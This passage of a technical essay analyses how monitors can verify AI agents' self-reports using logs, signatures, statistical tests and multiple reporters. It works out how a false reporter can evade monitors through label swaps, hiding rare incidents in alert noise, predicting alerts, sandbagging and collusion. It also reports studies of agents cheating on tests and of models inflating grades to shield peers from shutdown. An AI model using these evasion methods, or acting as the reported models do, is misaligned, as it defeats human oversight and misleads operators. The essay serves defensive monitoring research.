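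Predictable text is a more serious obstacle for reports. If the model is 99% sure of the next bit, the match rate is only 51%, and if the model is certain, the text contains no information about the seed. A log line such as "14 tests passed" leaves the sampler almost no choice. The mark doesn't require the model's cooperation, but the model controls these probabilities, and if it writes very predictable text, there is little room for the mark.

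Earlier robust watermarking schemes generally needed the entropy per token to grow with the size of the vocabulary. In *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) describe a scheme that needs only one bit of entropy in a constant fraction of the tokens and can still withstand random substitutions at rates approaching one half. To handle random deletions as well, they either need a stronger code that nobody has constructed or must assume that embedding errors occur at random, an assumption they call unrealistic for ordinary language.

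They also discuss the *emoji attack*, in which a user asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis. Designers can defend against this attack when the emojis follow a regular pattern, but it is less clear how to keep the mark detectable when the emojis appear at random or make up most of the text.

An operator who relies on a watermark to attribute a report must also consider forgery. The usual guarantee against false positives covers only text written without knowledge of the keys or of marked outputs. Lin, Shahabi and Song point out in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) that someone who has seen marked text could use it to construct a very different text that the detector also accepts. An opponent could do this to falsely attribute a report to a model.

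Lin and colleagues constructed the first undetectable watermark that is both robust and unforgeable, using signatures that remain valid for texts close to the signed one but not for distant ones. Their detector can also recover the original passage from an altered copy, so a monitor could compare the two and see what changed. So far the guarantee covers only substitutions, so it does not apply if even one word is inserted.

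For now, a watermark can provide supporting evidence of where a long passage of free text came from, but it cannot replace a signature on the original record. The operator can keep an exact copy of that signed record alongside any edited version.

### Who holds the key and who writes the log

A valid tag proves that someone with the key approved exactly this text, but not that the text is true. If an agent deletes a backup and writes "no files deleted", a signature will protect that false sentence all the way to the monitor. The tag's value as evidence therefore depends on who can use the key.

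| Who holds the signing key | What a valid signature establishes | Who can still create a false record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The text came from the agent's environment and nobody altered it afterwards | The agent, or anyone who takes over its environment |
| The software that runs the agent's tools | The software recorded this action | Anyone who controls that software |
| An outside log service | The entry existed when the service received it | Whoever submits entries to the service |

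The second arrangement is usually the best starting point. When an agent asks to delete a file, the software that carries out the request can record the command and its result before returning anything to the agent. The record doesn't depend on the agent's description of its own work. But it covers only actions that pass through that software, so a script the agent starts on another machine may do things that are never logged.

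The operator can combine this arrangement with an outside service that stores the hourly fingerprints. The tool software's signatures then provide evidence of what happened, and the service prevents the operator from rewriting the history later. If the software used a MAC instead of a signature, the monitor would hold the same key and could forge entries too.

An investigator can audit the arrangement by listing every account and process that can use the signing key, write to the log, or change the software that does either. If the agent's credentials give it access to any of these accounts or processes, the log is not independent of the agent, and the monitor has to check it against evidence from another source.

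## Checking an untrusted report against independent evidence

Suppose an agent makes a destructive change and reports that nothing happened. In the five-bit code from the first section, the true report is 10101 and the agent sends 00000. If the channel flips one bit, the monitor corrects the error and recovers 00000, so the code has protected the false report. A signature would protect it too, as the previous section explained. *What Information Survives Authenticated Byzantine Communication?* (Mallick and Chebolu, 2026) states that a signature "authenticates the speaker, not the speaker's honesty."

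Under any code, an honest agent after a routine job and a dishonest one after a destructive job send the same signal, so the monitor must treat them alike. Cai, Deppe and Sangwan (2026), in *Communication with Adversarial Users*, survey channels on which some senders may be *false reporters*, who may send anything. They find one argument behind the impossibility proofs: if two situations give the receiver the same distribution of observations, the receiver can rely only on conclusions that hold in both. To learn whether a particular report is true, the monitor needs another source of evidence about what the agent did.

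### The part of a report that evidence can verify

In each job, a single untrusted reporter sees X, what really happened, while the monitor holds evidence Y, such as an entry in its own log. The pairs (X, Y) are independent draws from a joint distribution that the monitor knows. The reporter sees all the Xs before it sends any reports, and its reports may be false.

Now sort the possible values of X into groups. Two values x and x′ belong to the same group if they have the same effect on the evidence:

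P(Y = y | X = x) = P(Y = y | X = x′) for every y.

Write ψ(X) for the group that contains X. Statisticians call this the *minimal sufficient statistic*, because it keeps everything in X that helps to predict Y and drops the rest. Fitzi, Wolf and Wullschleger (2004), in *Pseudo-signatures, Broadcast, and Multi-party Computation from Correlated Randomness*, proved that a monitor who holds Y can verify ψ(X) and nothing finer. Anilkumar, Sangwan and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Distributed Function Computation*, state the positive half as a guarantee with two parts:

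- If the reporter is honest, the monitor almost certainly recovers ψ(X) for the series.
- If the reporter is dishonest, the monitor almost certainly either detects this or recovers groups that are wrong for only a vanishing share of jobs.

The test compares joint frequencies. The monitor counts how often each combination of report and evidence occurs, and rejects the series if any count is too far from what the known distribution predicts. Narayanan, Prabhakaran and colleagues, in *Complete Characterization of Broadcast and Pseudo-Signatures from Correlations*, show that a reporter who misstates the group in more than a small share of jobs passes with a probability that falls exponentially as the number of jobs grows. This holds even if the reporter plans its lies across the whole series. (They also corrected an error in the 2004 paper, but it concerned a different theorem.)

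At least one group has an evidence distribution that is not a mixture of the others, so if the reporter gives that group's label to a job from another group, the distribution of evidence under the label changes. To pass the test, the reporter must therefore give the label only to true members, and it must label all of them because the label has to appear as often as expected. The same argument then applies to the remaining groups.

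The negative half relies on a strategy for lying. The reporter finds the group that contains the true X, then picks its report at random from the values in that group, in their usual proportions. These reports have exactly the same joint distribution with the evidence as honest ones, so no amount of data can distinguish the two.

### Visible and invisible wrongs

Suppose jobs come in three kinds and the monitor's own log raises alerts at these rates:

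| What happened | Example | Chance of an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | An ordinary clean-up | 2% |
| Visibly wrong | The agent deletes a backup | 80% |
| Invisibly wrong | The agent plants a subtle fault in a program | 2% |

Routine and invisibly wrong jobs have the same effect on the log, so the monitor cannot use it to tell them apart. It can verify only whether a job was visibly wrong.

Suppose 10 of the day's 10,000 jobs are visibly wrong and 5 are invisibly wrong, and the monitor knows these rates. To keep the totals right, a false reporter might call the 10 visibly wrong jobs routine and label 10 routine jobs as visibly wrong. With honest labels, about 8 of the 10 jobs labeled visibly wrong would have alerts, but with the false labels, usually none would. An honest reporter would produce a set with no alerts only about once in ten million days, so the monitor would detect the lie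 almost immediately.

The same trick works for the invisibly wrong jobs. The reporter calls the 5 real ones routine and labels 5 routine jobs as invisibly wrong. The totals are still correct, and the alert rate is 2% under both labels, so no one can detect the swap from the log. An engineer might detect it by inspecting the five jobs.

In practice, an operator rarely knows how many incidents to expect, since that is usually what the reports are for. The reporter can then simply call every job routine. The only remaining sign is a slightly high alert rate among the "routine" jobs. Ten thousand truly routine jobs produce about 200 alerts, and the ten hidden incidents add

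10 × (0.80 − 0.02) = 7.8.

By chance alone, the daily number of alerts varies with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so an excess of about 8 on one day means nothing. Over D days the excess grows to 7.8D and the standard deviation to 14√D. The excess reaches three standard deviations, a common threshold for detection, when

D = (3 × 14 / 7.8)² ≈ 29 days.

After those four weeks, the reporter has hidden about 290 incidents, and the monitor still has only an even chance of seeing a count above the threshold. It needs about 59 days for a 90% chance.

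Some lies can also be undetectable to a monitor that doesn't know the incident rates. Suppose there were a fourth kind of job, with an alert rate of 41%. A reporter could give that label to equal numbers of routine and visibly wrong jobs, and the jobs with that label would have an alert rate of exactly 41%. A monitor could notice the lie only if it knew how common each kind of job should be.

### Why rare events are the hard case

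Under the theorem, a false reporter who escapes detection can corrupt only a small share of the results. But as noted earlier, visible wrongs occur in only 0.1% of jobs, so a monitor that tolerates errors in 0.1% of jobs could miss every one. The guarantee is useful for frequent misconduct, such as cheating on a tenth of all tasks, but weak for the rare, serious acts that monitors most need to find.

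The probability of error also falls exponentially with more data, but the decline can be slow. Mallick and Chebolu use *Chernoff information*, the fastest exponential rate at which the error of a test between two hypotheses can fall as data accumulates. For the all-routine lie, this is about 0.04 per day, so each further day of logs reduces the chance of a wrong conclusion by only about 4%.

In general, if the reporter hides m visible incidents a day among N jobs, and the log raises alerts on a share s of visible wrongs and a share q of routine jobs, the time to a three-sigma excess is about

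D = 9Nq(1 − q) / (m²(s − q)²) days.

Because m is squared, a reporter that hides a tenth as many incidents can continue for a hundred times as long. If it hides one incident a day instead of ten, the monitor needs about eight years to detect this.

Engineers who study *covert communication*, in which a sender tries to keep a watcher from noticing that it is transmitting, have found a similar relationship. According to *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024), the longest message that can stay hidden grows only with the square root of the number of channel uses. In the alert example, a reporter can hide about 18 visible incidents in a day, or about 340 in a year, before it shifts the alert count by one standard deviation. The year has 365 times as many jobs but gives cover for only 19 times as many lies. Systematic lying therefore becomes easier to detect as jobs accumulate,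 but the number of incidents that can be hidden still grows, which is a problem for an operator who cares about each one.

This comparison assumes that the operator knows the monitor's false-alert rate exactly. *Bounds on Covert Capacity with Sub-Exponential Random Slot Selection* (2024) notes that the watcher's uncertainty can break the square-root law. If the operator knows the 2% rate only to within 0.1 percentage points, a reporter can hide about 13 visible incidents a day indefinitely, because the extra alerts fall within that margin. An honest reporter could also come under suspicion if a software update raised the false-alert rate from 2% to 2.1%. The theorem also assumes that jobs are independent. If false alerts came in bursts of ten, the 29 days would become about ten months.

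An operator can shorten the time to detection by identifying the causes of some false alerts. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, study a watcher who subtracts known signals before looking for a hidden one. How much a sender can hide depends on the noise left over, including any error in the subtraction. If scheduled maintenance accounts for three quarters of the false alerts and the monitor can discard those, the false-alert rate drops to 0.5% and detection takes about a week. At a rate of 0.02%, there would be two false alerts a day, and eight more would stand out on the first day.

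Checking individual alerts is often better than waiting for the statistics. The day's roughly 208 alerts include about 8 of the 10 hidden incidents, so an engineer who checks every alert will find those incidents that day. When even one occurrence of an act is too many, the operator needs evidence that is almost never wrong, such as a direct check that the backup still exists.

### What makes evidence independent

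To be useful, independent evidence must depend on the conduct but not on the reporter, meaning that once the conduct is fixed, nothing else connects the evidence with the report. In the misconfigured AISI evaluation described earlier, the security alert met this condition because it responded to what the model did and not to the model's account of it. An alert rule that reads the agent's own summary of a job does not meet it, because a false summary also changes the alert.

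An agent can also defeat the test without altering the evidence if it can see the day's alerts before it reports. It pairs each visibly wrong job that raised an alert with a routine job that raised a false one, and each visibly wrong job that raised no alert with a routine job that also raised none. Then it swaps the labels within each pair. With about 200 false alerts a day, it has more than enough routine jobs to pair with its ten incidents. Every count in the monitor's table stays the same, but all ten incidents are reported as routine.

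This is why Narayanan and colleagues require that the reporter have no information about Y beyond what X provides. An agent that can predict each alert from the alert rules violates this condition just as much as one that can read the log. If it can predict every alert perfectly, the monitor can verify only what the log already shows.

An operator can prevent much of this by requiring the agent to submit a final report before anyone releases the evidence, and by denying the agent's account read access to the alerts and their rules. Random checks chosen after the report arrives are particularly useful because the agent cannot know in advance which jobs they will cover.

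### What an evaluator can tell apart

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, asks a similar question about evaluators in general, without using probabilities. Two situations belong to the same *cell* if an agent, which may be an AI system or a person, perceives them as identical. The cells together form the agent's *partition*. Mahran assumes that an agent's output depends on the situation only through what the agent perceives, so an evaluator must give the same verdict on any two situations in one cell. The groups in the theorem above are a noisy version of these cells. If the log had no random errors, two kinds of job would share a group exactly when they produced the same log entry.

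In Mahran's example, a judge marks worked solutions but reads only the final digit. The reasoning may be valid or flawed, so there are twenty possible solutions, which the judge sorts into ten groups by digit. The judge can't tell a model that understands the reasoning from one that ignores it if both give the same replies. But a model that misreads an 8 as a 3 must treat both digits alike, so the judge will catch it on one of them. Passing the judge's tests therefore proves that a model makes every distinction the judge makes, but doesn't show whether it can make others.

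Mahran turns this into the *echo test*, in which the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply that looks identical to it. No test that the evaluator can grade reveals more about which inputs a model distinguishes. Even if it replies at random, a model that confuses two inputs the evaluator can tell apart passes the test on both with probability at most one quarter.

The theory implies that a model can *sandbag*, or deliberately perform below its ability, by imitating any weaker model whose distinctions it can also draw. It works out how the weaker model would perceive each input and gives that model's reply. If the imitation is exact, no evaluator that only observes behaviour can detect it, however perceptive the evaluator is. An evaluator can detect an inexact imitation only by testing an input on which the replies differ and perceiving the difference. Even then, the evaluator learns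 only that this is not the weaker model, which doesn't prove that the model is concealing its ability.

A detector that treats failure on the echo test as a sign of concealment would do worse than chance here. With exhaustive testing, it would flag every honest model that lacks one of the evaluator's distinctions and never flag a stronger model that carefully presents itself as the evaluator's equal. Mahran recommends including honest but weak models when testing any such detector.

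Self-reports have a similar asymmetry. A test can refute a model's claim to distinguish two inputs that it actually confuses. But a model that falsely claims to confuse two inputs can act as though it does, and no behavioural test will refute the claim. A model's denial that it has a dangerous ability is therefore weak evidence on its own. Even an honest model can't discover from its own perceptions which inputs it confuses.

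These results concern what is possible in principle. Finding and computing a perfect imitation may be very difficult, and the theory doesn't cover models that remember earlier tests. Evaluators can also change the model as well as observe it. Mahran cites experiments in which Tice and colleagues added noise to the weights of models instructed to underperform. The models' scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. This doesn't contradict the theory, because a model with altered weights is a different agent and may no longer follow the instruction.

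### When another monitor adds something

In this theory, a set of monitors can distinguish two situations if at least one member can. A new monitor therefore extends what the set can distinguish if and only if it can tell apart two situations that no existing monitor can.

In the three-state example, a second log that responds only to visible wrongs fails this test. Suppose the operator instead checks each changed program against a set of reference results, and this check raises alerts on 1% of routine jobs, 1% of visibly wrong ones and 60% of invisibly wrong ones. Each kind of job now affects the combined evidence differently, so the monitor can eventually catch lies about invisible wrongs. If five are hidden a day, a three-sigma excess of alerts takes about 102 days to appear.

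The rule does not cover random errors, which extra copies of a monitor can reduce. A second log of the first kind would therefore still help detect visible wrongs faster if its false alerts were unrelated to the first log's.

### What a controlled signal can hide

Most operators read several signals, and the agent may control one of them. Mahran proves that the agent can make the monitor mistake situation s for situation s′ by falsifying that signal if and only if every other signal reads the same in both situations and the controlled signal would normally differ.

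Take an agent that controls its reasoning trace but not the file log or the network log:

| What the agent did | Honest trace | File log | Network log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited a program and made a mistake | An edit | Program changed | Quiet |
| Planted the same fault on purpose | An edit with a planted fault | Program changed | Quiet |
| Edited the program and deleted a backup | An edit and a deletion | Program changed, backup gone | Quiet |
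| Edited the program and sent data out | An edit and an upload | Program changed | Large upload |

The agent can write "an edit" in all four cases. After a deletion or an upload, no situation is consistent with all three readings, so the monitor knows that something is wrong. After a planted fault, all three readings are consistent with an honest mistake, so the monitor can distinguish sabotage from error only by the trace, which the agent controls.

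A monitor that looks at one output at a time cannot detect a hidden message if the code doesn't change how often each type of output the monitor can distinguish appears. For example, a code might swap two phrases that the agent normally uses equally often. The swap becomes detectable if the agent's work changes so that it would normally use one phrase more than the other. A code stays hidden under every pattern of use only if it replaces each output with one that the monitor cannot distinguish from it.

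The proof about controlled signals requires the monitor to compare the signals with each other, the uncontrolled signals to stay accurate whatever the agent does to the controlled one, and all the signals to be free of random noise.

A log that the agent cannot write to comes closest to meeting these conditions. But somebody has to compare it with the report for every job, or contradictions will go unnoticed. Real logs are also noisy. Without noise, a single hidden deletion would expose the agent, but with a 2% false-alert rate it took four weeks of deletions. The partition determines which lies the monitor can ever catch, and noise affects how long it takes to catch them.

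Both theories also take the agent's conduct as given. In the frequency theorem, chance decides whether a job is visibly or invisibly wrong. A real agent may be able to choose, and if it knows what the logs record, it can do harm that they don't record, such as planting a fault instead of deleting a backup. A fall in visible incidents after the operator installs a log, even a perfect one, therefore doesn't prove that the agent is behaving better.

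A model writes both its reasoning trace and its answer, so the trace is not independent evidence for the answer. Comparing them can still expose a lie, because both come from one computation and changing the trace may also change the answer. Mahran cites tests by Li, Phuong and Siegel, who told models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, while a monitor checked whether their answers fitted their reasoning. The check was much weaker when the models knew about the monitor, which then approved 16–36% of the successful attempts, compared with 2–6% when they did not know. Most models also sandbagged less successfully when they tried to hide it.

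**Readings of internal activity.** A *probe* is a program that tests for a particular pattern in a model's internal activations. If its reading differs between two situations, the model must represent them differently. But the model may also distinguish situations that give the same reading, so finding no sign of deception does not prove that there is none. Probe readings are also noisy and graded, while the theory assumes exact ones.

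A probe provides independent evidence only to the extent that the model cannot shape the activations the probe reads. Training might give a model that control without anyone intending it. In the experiments by Anwar and colleagues described earlier, rewarding a monitor's approval produced traces that misled the monitor. Rewarding clean probe readings could likewise produce activations that mislead the probe. Operators who want a probe to remain independent should keep its readings out of the training reward.

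## Combining several reporters when some may be false

When an operator has no evidence that an agent cannot influence, it can ask several reporters about the same job. If three monitors each misread 1% of reports at random, their majority misses about one incident a year in the running example. If one of the three is instead a false reporter that always gives the wrong verdict, the majority is wrong whenever either honest monitor misreads a report. The operator then misses about 73 incidents a year and gets about 200 false alarms a day, twice as many of each as with a single honest monitor. With five monitors, one of them false, the majority is wrong only when at least two honest monitors misread the same report, and the totals fall to about two missed incidents a year and six false alarms a day.

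With n monitors, the majority verdict is right as long as fewer than n/2 of them are wrong, whether deliberately or by accident. Identifying a false monitor is almost as useful as getting the right answer, because the operator can then discard that monitor's verdict, which turns an error into an erasure.

### The Byzantine generals and the one-third limit

False reporters are called Byzantine, after a puzzle that Lamport, Shostak and Pease published in 1982. Byzantine generals camped around a city must decide whether to attack. They communicate only by messenger, and some generals are traitors who may send any message. All loyal generals must reach the same decision, and they must follow their commander's order if the commander is loyal. They can meet both requirements if and only if fewer than a third of the generals are traitors (Kosut and Tong, 2007, *Distributed Source Coding in the Presence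 of Byzantine Sensors*).

Suppose a commander sends orders to two lieutenants, and one of the three may be a traitor. Lieutenant A hears "attack" from the commander, but lieutenant B says the commander's order was "retreat". Either B is lying or the commander sent two different orders. A can't tell which, so A must attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal B who heard "retreat" must retreat. So if the commander is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

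A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant compares the order it received with the orders the other two say they received, and follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two has two true copies and one false one, so the majority is correct. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants compare the same three orders and reach the same result.

The limit holds because the generals have no trusted centre, a traitor can tell different people different things, and nobody can prove what someone else said. Signatures remove the last condition. B cannot forge a signed order from the commander, and if the commander signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants will discover it when they compare them. If messages also arrive within a known time, the loyal generals can agree no matter how many traitors there are.

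Sending all reports to a single trusted monitor also reduces the number of reporters needed. If every reporter saw the same fact, an honest majority is enough, so tolerating one liar takes three reporters and tolerating two takes five, compared with four and seven generals. The one-third limit matters to an operator whose monitors run on separate machines and must decide jointly, without signatures or a central server, whether to stop a job.

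### Three sensors, one of them false

Voting requires reporters that observed the same thing, but different logs usually record different, overlapping parts of a job. Kosut and Tong study sensors with correlated observations, where an intruder has reprogrammed some of the sensors. The intruder knows the code and may know everything the other sensors observed. The decoder must recover what every honest sensor observed, even if it never identifies which sensors are honest.

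Suppose three logs each record four bits about a job. One bit appears only in that log, one is common to all three, and each pair of logs shares one more. There are then seven different bits, which we treat as independent coin flips. Sending all three logs in full takes 12 bits. If none of the logs is false, *Slepian–Wolf coding* can remove the overlap even though each log is encoded separately, and the total falls to H(X₁X₂X₃) = 7 bits.

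Now log 3 is false. It correctly reports whatever it shares with log 1, but it replaces the bit it shares only with log 2 with a new coin flip. The decoder finds that logs 1 and 2 agree, that logs 1 and 3 agree, and that logs 2 and 3 conflict on half the jobs. Log 1 cannot be the false log, because logs 2 and 3 would then both be correct and would not conflict. But a false log 2 could have produced the same pattern, so the decoder has to collect both versions of the disputed bit, and the total rises to 8.

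In general, the false sensor invents its data from the conditional distribution p(x₃|x₁), so that it fits sensor 1 and ignores sensor 2. The reported values then have entropy

H(X₁X₂X₃) + I(X₂;X₃|X₁).

The added term is the information that sensors 2 and 3 normally share beyond what both share with sensor 1. Since any sensor might be the false one, the decoder must allow for the largest of the three such terms. If two of the three may be false, the decoder can't rely on any overlap and needs 12 bits again.

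To average 8 bits per round, the decoder requests data in steps. It takes all four bits from log 1, then two bits each from logs 2 and 3, which are enough if those logs are consistent with log 1. If one is inconsistent, the decoder requests the rest of that log's data and removes that log and log 1 from its list of pairs that could both be accurate. It can remove at most two pairs, so over many rounds these extra requests add almost nothing to the average.

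### Why honest sensors choose their encoding at random

Leaving out the information that reports share makes a false report harder to detect, because many different observations produce the same shortened message. Suppose an accurate log sends only the last two digits of a suspicious job's number, so that it sends 12 for job 4,012. An attacker who knows this can make another log name job 7,312 instead, and the accurate log's message will seem to confirm it.

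The honest log can prevent this by picking the divisor at random and sending it with the remainder, because the false number was chosen before the divisor was known. If the divisor is 97, job 4,012 gives a remainder of 35 and job 7,312 gives 37, so the false number no longer matches. In Kosut and Tong's scheme, each sensor likewise picks an encoding function at random from a set of similar ones and sends the decoder its choice.

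For the three logs, the costs are as follows.

| Method | Bits per job |
|---|---|
| All logs honest, overlap removed | 7 |
| One may be false, decoder requests bits as needed | 8 |
| One may be false, fixed message lengths, random encoding | 9 |
| One may be false, fixed message lengths, no randomness | 12 |

If three logs send messages of fixed length and do not randomize their encoding, they cannot use their overlap to send fewer bits. The 9-bit figure holds only if the false log has no access to the others' messages before it sends its own, and Kosut and Tong think random encoding with fixed lengths relies on an assumption that is unrealistic in most cases.

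Most operators have room to store all 12 bits. Their problem is deciding what to believe when the logs disagree, and this scheme keeps both versions without resolving the disagreement.

### Two reporters, at most one of them false

Anilkumar and colleagues also determined which facts a monitor can recover from two reporters. Let X₁ and X₂ be what the reporters saw, Y the monitor's own evidence, and f the function the monitor wants to know. At most one reporter is false, and it knows only its own observation. The monitor succeeds if it either identifies the false reporter or recovers f on all but a vanishing share of jobs.

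Sometimes two explanations fit the same reports. Under "first lies", the true observation was some other value X̃₁, and reporter 1 turned it into X₁ without further knowledge of X₂ or Y. Under "second lies", reporter 2 turned X̃₂ into X₂ in the same way. The theorem says that the monitor can succeed if and only if, whenever both explanations fit,

f(X̃₁, X₂, Y) = f(X₁, X̃₂, Y).

The condition is necessary because the monitor sees the same data in both cases. It can't accuse either reporter without risking a false accusation, so it must give an answer that is right in both cases. To show that the condition is sufficient, Anilkumar and colleagues give a decoder that checks which explanations fit the observed frequencies. If only one explanation fits, the decoder names the reporter it implicates. Otherwise, it computes f from the reports as they stand.

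Suppose a scheduler assigns each job at random to one of two servers, and an agent then moves 10% of the jobs to the other server. A monitor that sees only where each job finished can't tell which jobs the agent moved, because half the jobs finish on each server whether or not the agent moves any. But the monitor can check the scheduler's report of the assignments, since 90% of jobs should finish where they were assigned. If the scheduler misstated a share e of the assignments, the share of jobs that finished somewhere other than their reported server would rise from 10% to 10% + 0.8e. If the report is accurate, the monitor can find every move by comparing each job's assigned server with the one where it finished.

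Suppose the agent tries to hide its moves by reporting invented ones at the usual 10% rate. The reports then contradict the evidence on 18% of jobs, and the contradictions are concentrated on jobs where the agent reports a move. The scheduler couldn't have arranged this pattern because it doesn't know what the agent will report, so the monitor identifies the agent as the false reporter.

Both reporters also see whether a job opened a customer's file, which happens in 5% of jobs. The monitor has no independent evidence of this. If a false agent replaces its true answers with random ones that are "yes" 5% of the time, the two reporters contradict each other on 9.5% of jobs. A false scheduler could have produced the same figures. The monitor therefore knows that one of them lied but can never find out which, so it cannot tell whether the disputed jobs opened a customer's file.

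### What collusion changes

The scheduler could not protect the agent because it did not have the agent's information. If the two cooperate, they can report that a moved job started on the server where it finished, and invent an equal number of moves elsewhere. Every frequency then matches an honest record, and the function that passed before now fails.

For larger groups, the monitor lists every set of liars that could explain the data. If all the sets have a member in common, it identifies that reporter as a liar. Otherwise, it can recover f only if every set implies the same value.

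This rule sometimes allows more liars than a vote would, because the number a monitor can tolerate depends on what each liar can know. In an example by Anilkumar and colleagues, two of three reporters may be false. Reporter 1 always sees a random bit, and the monitor sees it half the time. When the monitor sees the bit, reporters 2 and 3 see it too. When it doesn't, exactly one of them does. Suppose reporters 1 and 2 collude. They can safely lie only when reporter 2 saw nothing, since they then know that the monitor saw nothing either. Their lies produce conflicts between reporters 1 and 3 on jobs where reporter 2 reports seeing nothing. Only a pair that includes reporter 2 could have caused that pattern, so the monitor can identify reporter 2 as false.

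### When one agent influences every sensor

An agent may also be able to fool all the sensors at once, even though each works as designed. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines *measurement tampering* as an AI system manipulating several measurements so that it appears to have achieved a result when it has not.

One of their four datasets consists of short Python programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault containing a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while other code makes the vault always report the right shine and description. All three measurements are then positive even though the diamond is gone.

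The training data included 5,000 programs simple enough to rule out tampering and 20,000 harder ones. Of the harder programs, 40% had three positive readings and a diamond, and 10% had three positive readings and no diamond. Three positive readings were therefore wrong one time in five. The researchers chose these proportions, so this is not an estimate of how often tampering happens. The task was to separate real from fake positives without correct labels for the harder programs. The researchers' methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but did not reach the best possible performance.

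Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into the programs by hand, but by 2026 models were doing simple versions of it themselves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes agents that passed a faulty software test by recognising its input and returning the expected answer, although their instructions forbade this.

The earlier paper *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studied the same weakness in the signals that train AI systems. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The paper proves that without some assumption about the corruption, no learning method can do well in the worst case. Any world with true rewards r has a mirror world with true rewards 1 − r, where a different corruption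 makes the robot observe the same rewards, so a strategy that does well in one world does badly in the other.

They trace part of the problem to the fact that the robot learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so it gets no reading that contradicts the false one in the shower. The remedy is *decoupled* feedback, which gives the robot information about states other than its current one. If at most q states give corrupt readings, the robot can learn the true reward of any state that it can observe from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states by taking the majority reading. With two corrupt states, observing from five states is enough. This suits sensor faults that depend on where the robot is and not on which state it is observing. But if every state can be corrupt in a consistent way, the robot cannot distinguish that from no corruption.

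The same theorem gives an operator reason to check a backup from a machine the agent has never been able to reach, rather than run five checks inside a sandbox the agent controls, because all five are corrupt viewpoints.

### Whether agents that watch each other fail independently

If no such machine is available, the operator may have agents check each other's work. But models share innocent mistakes, as an earlier section described, and experiments from 2026 suggest that their misconduct is not independent either.

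Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agent sessions. The agents worked on programming problems that each had a faulty test, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. If three agents each cheated independently at the 7% rate, all three would cheat on about one problem in 3,000. If one cheated at the 7% rate and the other two copied it at the 94% rate, all three would cheat on about one in 16. This comparison is rough because it combines figures from two experiments.

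In one study, rejecting a cheat did not undo its effect. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. The reviewer was gpt-5.6-luna, which also did most of the cheating, so a model may recognise a violation as a reviewer and still copy it as a worker. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the cheating from spreading. Reviewers should probably not see each other's verdicts before giving their own.

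Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no submission was marked as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents helped, but in smaller teams 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning about a cheat already marked as accepted.

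These results may not hold for every team, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, all the tasks were programming problems, and one model accounted for 80% of the sessions. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But another study Vaid cites found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so an operator should test its own mix of models before relying on one of them to stop the copying.

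Agents can also fail together because each leaves the checking to someone else. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had a manager and eight programmers, all copies of one model, build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. No program could meet both the task's target for catching cases and its limit on costs. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for programs by a single agent. For four other models, the gap ranged from about 1 to 36 points.

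Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program and less likely to fix the harm when they found it. Differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted for 84% of the gap. Mutual review did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any file, and to give every agent a written safety specification. The study used only Claude models, and on a second task, a news recommender, the same behaviours explained less of the gap. Still, an operator who adds monitors should make one of them explicitly responsible for the whole path.

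A monitor may also lie to protect the agent it is judging. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), all eight models tested took some action to protect another model from shutdown, although nobody had asked them to. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* describes one set-up, in which a company shuts down any agent scoring below a threshold such as 80, and a model must grade a peer whose work deserves a lower score. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some models graded accurately when they thought people were watching and inflated the scores when they did not. A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, found that the effect's strength hardly changed between successive stages of one open model's training.

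These scenarios explicitly tell the judge the consequence of a low grade. But they show that a judge and an agent can behave like colluders without exchanging a message, which defeats any scheme that assumes reporters lie independently. An operator can measure the bias by having the judge grade the same work with and without the shutdown rule, and can leave the consequences of a grade out of the judge's instructions.

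### Alarms from logical inconsistency

If two judges give different answers to the same yes-or-no question, at least one is wrong, so disagreement reveals errors even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose an operator requires each of two monitors to judge at least 98% of the day's 10,000 reports correctly. Each may make at most 200 mistakes, so if they disagree on more than 400 reports, at least one has failed the requirement.

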